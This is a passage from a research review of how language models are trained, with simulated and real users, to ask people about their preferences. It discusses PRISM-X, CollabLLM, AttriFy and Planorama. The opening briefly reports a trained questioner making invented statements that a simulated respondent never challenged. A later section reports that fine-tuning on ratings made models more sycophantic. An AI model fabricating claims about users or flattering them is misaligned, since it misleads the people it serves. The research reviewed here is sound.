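Training evidently did not discourage the invented statements, because the respondent never contradicted them. A real person might have said "I never told you that" and stopped answering. The printed conversation doesn't show that they earned a higher reward, however. Four of the five replies were uninformative, and the paper doesn't compare rewards with and without the invented statements.

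The choice of respondent also affects which honest questions earn a reward. Suppose a user avoids meat, avoids olives, and has twenty minutes to cook. The questioner gets a point for each of these facts it learns. The replies in the table are invented.

| Question | Brief respondent | Talkative respondent |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you eat meat?" | "No." (1 point) | "No, and I can't stand olives." (2 points) |
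| "What should I know about you?" | "Nothing in particular." (0 points) | "I don't eat meat or olives, and I'm in a hurry." (3 points) |

Training with the brief respondent teaches the model to ask about meat, while training with the talkative one teaches it to ask the general question. Real people can behave either way, so neither respondent is always realistic. Many participants in the GATE study, for example, said more than the question required. A questioner trained with only one kind of respondent may do worse with the other, much as STaR-GATE's advantage shrank when a different model answered.

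### Simulated and real judgements in PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of simulated and real users. It shows how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. The study tests personalisation, and none of its models learned to ask people about their preferences.

In 2023, 1,500 people had described how they wanted AI models to behave and rated many responses. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

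- **Generic.** An unmodified Llama 3.1 8B.
- **Prompted.** A Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.
- **Pooled.** Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together.
- **Personal.** The same, but with an additional set of learned numbers for each participant, based on that person's own ratings.

Each participant talked to all four models about four subjects and ranked the models each time. They chose the personal model's first response most often (31.8% of the time), followed by those of the pooled (28.5%), generic (22.0%) and prompted (17.7%) models. After full conversations, participants rated the personal model only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. As with CAPE, most of the benefit came from information about what people in general like.

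Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the participant's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

Across all participants, the simulated rankings matched the real ones closely, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. These correlations are limited evidence of agreement, because each is based on only four data points, one per model. The simulation given the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, whereas the study had found a small difference in the opposite direction.

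The simulations did much worse at predicting what an individual would prefer. The table compares them with people's own consistency, measured by how often the model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first.

| Measure | Real people | GPT-4o reading real conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the participant's favourite (25% by chance) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
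| Ranked the first model shown as best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last model shown as best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The comparison in the last column is a harsh test of GPT-4o, which was ranking different conversations from the ones the participant had. But its bias towards the first model is a clear flaw. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order every time, so the bias distorted each trial but averaged out across about 1,900 of them, which helps to explain why the overall rankings agreed when individual ones did not.

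GPT-4o also talked differently from the people it simulated. An automated grader scored both on several traits from 1 to 10. The simulated users agreed with and flattered the models far more (3.4 compared with 1.2), revealed more about themselves (3.9 compared with 2.5) and wrote much less naturally (2.3 compared with 7.3). Simulated users often chose general policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

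A questioner trained with such users would adapt to people who disclose a lot and rarely disagree. This supports Bose and colleagues' decision to instruct their respondent to say little. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have since developed better ways to simulate people. The problem may extend to models that act as judges. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which studies personalised research assistants, found that language models predicted real users' satisfaction unreliably, whether prompted with zero, three or six examples.

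### Trials of trained questioners with people

A few researchers have tested models trained to ask questions on real people. In the CollabLLM study, 201 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Each conversation had at least eight turns. Participants gave CollabLLM's documents an average of 8.50 out of 10, and 56.9% rated them very good, compared with 39.3% for the original model.

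The comparison with the prompted model is the most relevant for judging what training adds. People finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM, partly because the prompted model often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it had asked "the same questions over and over". Training did not entirely solve this, since a CollabLLM user also had to repeat information. The study tested co-writing, where questions are only part of what makes an assistant useful, so it doesn't measure how well CollabLLM finds out what someone wants.

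The image study by Pranav M R and colleagues focuses more directly on questions, and it shows that a skill learned with simulated users can carry over to real ones. But the task kept most of the simulation's assumptions, because participants brought only their own patience to it and took their answers from a target picture.

Smaller trials with real people add little evidence. Pranav M R and colleagues note that UserRL, an earlier system trained with simulated users, had a preliminary test with only five people. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people completed tasks with an agent trained to collaborate. They needed fewer steps than with the untrained model and rated the agent as more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, but the study did not test preference elicitation.

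None of these trials had a trained questioner find out people's own preferences and then act on them. The human studies of GATE and OPEN involved people's own preferences, but used language models that were not specially trained to ask questions. There is therefore no direct evidence that training a questioner makes it better at learning what real people want.

### Preferences that form during the questions

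People may not have a preference until someone asks, a difficulty that the image study avoided but that a trial with people's own preferences would face. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this with software that builds small interfaces on request, such as a study guide or a planner, and places questions and alternative designs inside them. Twelve people used it for three tasks each.

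Participants rated 169 of the preferences that the software's prompts had brought up, and said that 63% had occurred to them only when they saw the prompt. The prompts may have shaped these preferences as well as revealed them, since 79% of the choices people made through the prompts were alternatives the software had suggested. Participants also didn't tend to make the same design choices in later tasks, although only six pairs of choices were similar enough to compare.

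Broader preferences seem to last longer. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views. Nearly half edited the text when given the chance, but usually only slightly. Assuming a stable profile may therefore be reasonable for general preferences, such as a wish for direct answers, but not for how someone wants a particular page to look.

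The study by Kim and colleagues also provides some evidence about burden. Participants responded to 42% of the 330 prompts. They acted on 24% of prompts the first time they saw them, but on only 13% to 15% of those the software showed again. Yet they rated the prompts they ignored about as welcome as the ones they used (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Some said seeing the alternatives confirmed that they liked the existing design. One participant wanted "better questions, not more questions". The sample was small, and the study did not test a version of the software without the questions.

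Questions don't always make a preference clearer. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) examines vague criteria such as "originality" in an essay. In a first study with 62 people, descriptions that participants judged vaguer also produced a wider range of interpretations. The researchers used this result to build AttriFy, which estimates how many meanings a description still allows. It asks further questions while the estimate is high, and turns clearer descriptions into programs that score essays.

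In a second study, 32 people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chatbot that could create the same kind of programs. They reported no significant difference in how well the two helped them express what they meant. Average workload was nearly identical, at 43.3 and 43.1 out of 100. The chatbot asked questions too, so the study tests AttriFy's way of deciding when to ask, not whether asking helps.

Within a topic, AttriFy's estimate of vagueness rose after 46% of replies and fell after 48%. Some of these changes may be noise in the estimate, but people also added distinctions as they talked. One participant began with "strong reasoning", then required empirical evidence, credible sources and a way of combining the findings. In the Bayesian methods, each answer reduces uncertainty on average because the profile is fixed in advance. A real person may still be working out what they want, and a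 question can easily raise new issues for them.

Participants described both effects. One said a question made them search for what they valued in a narrative essay. Another complained that AttriFy kept returning to whether stories should leave loose ends, which didn't interest them at all.

People seem willing to be asked about their preferences. Participants in the PRISM-X survey rated methods that use explicit preferences or judgements 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological characteristics.

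### Questions can make people less careful

Being asked questions also affects how people treat the response that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, which the researchers had chosen in advance from candidates that GPT-5 generated. Each participant then received three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one proposed installing a lock in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

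People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading the responses, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 76% of the correct responses without changes, compared with 61%. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%.

Some of this extra trust was justified, because the responses followed the preferences people had just stated, while the other group received options chosen at random. The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better-tailored response. User satisfaction and acceptance rates are weak evidence that a questioner works well, because both can rise even when the response contains a serious mistake.

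### What people prefer and what helps them

Even a questioner that learned someone's preferences perfectly might not help them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) tested whether people prefer the plans that help them. On a website called Planorama, 126 people answered multi-step maths and trivia questions using plans written by language models. For each question, they saw two plans and chose the one they thought would help more. The website then gave them one of the two at random, so the researchers could compare what people chose with how well they did.

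The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. They measured a plan's helpfulness by how accurately and quickly people solved the question with it, after adjusting for each person's skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in only 52% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%.

For one trivia question, people had to find the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Most preferred a plan to look this up in one search, but that search could lead to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two simpler searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. People could not easily have predicted this without trying both plans.

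The figures probably understate how well people can judge which plan is more helpful. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the researchers must sometimes have mislabelled pairs of similar plans, which pushes the agreement towards 50%. But people were about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. This supports the researchers' conclusion, because it means differences in personal taste don't explain the gap.

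People can prefer responses that help them less, which limits any method that takes elicited preferences as its target. Li and colleagues' objective measures mismatch with the respondent's verdicts, and a gold response follows the respondent's profile. If someone prefers short plans but solves more problems with detailed ones, a better questioner will more reliably lead the solver to the less helpful plan. In PRISM-X, participants gave higher ratings to responses that agreed with or flattered them more, even after adjusting for length, and fine-tuning on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic.

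The limit matters less when enjoyment is the goal, as with a film or a bowl of pasta. It matters more for medical explanations, teaching or investments, where people can prefer something that serves them badly. Balepur and colleagues recommend training models on how well people perform when they use a response. Simulation is a poor substitute for testing with people here too. When a GPT-4o agent followed the same plans, the plan that worked better for the agent was also more helpful to people in only 57% of maths questions and 63% of trivia questions.
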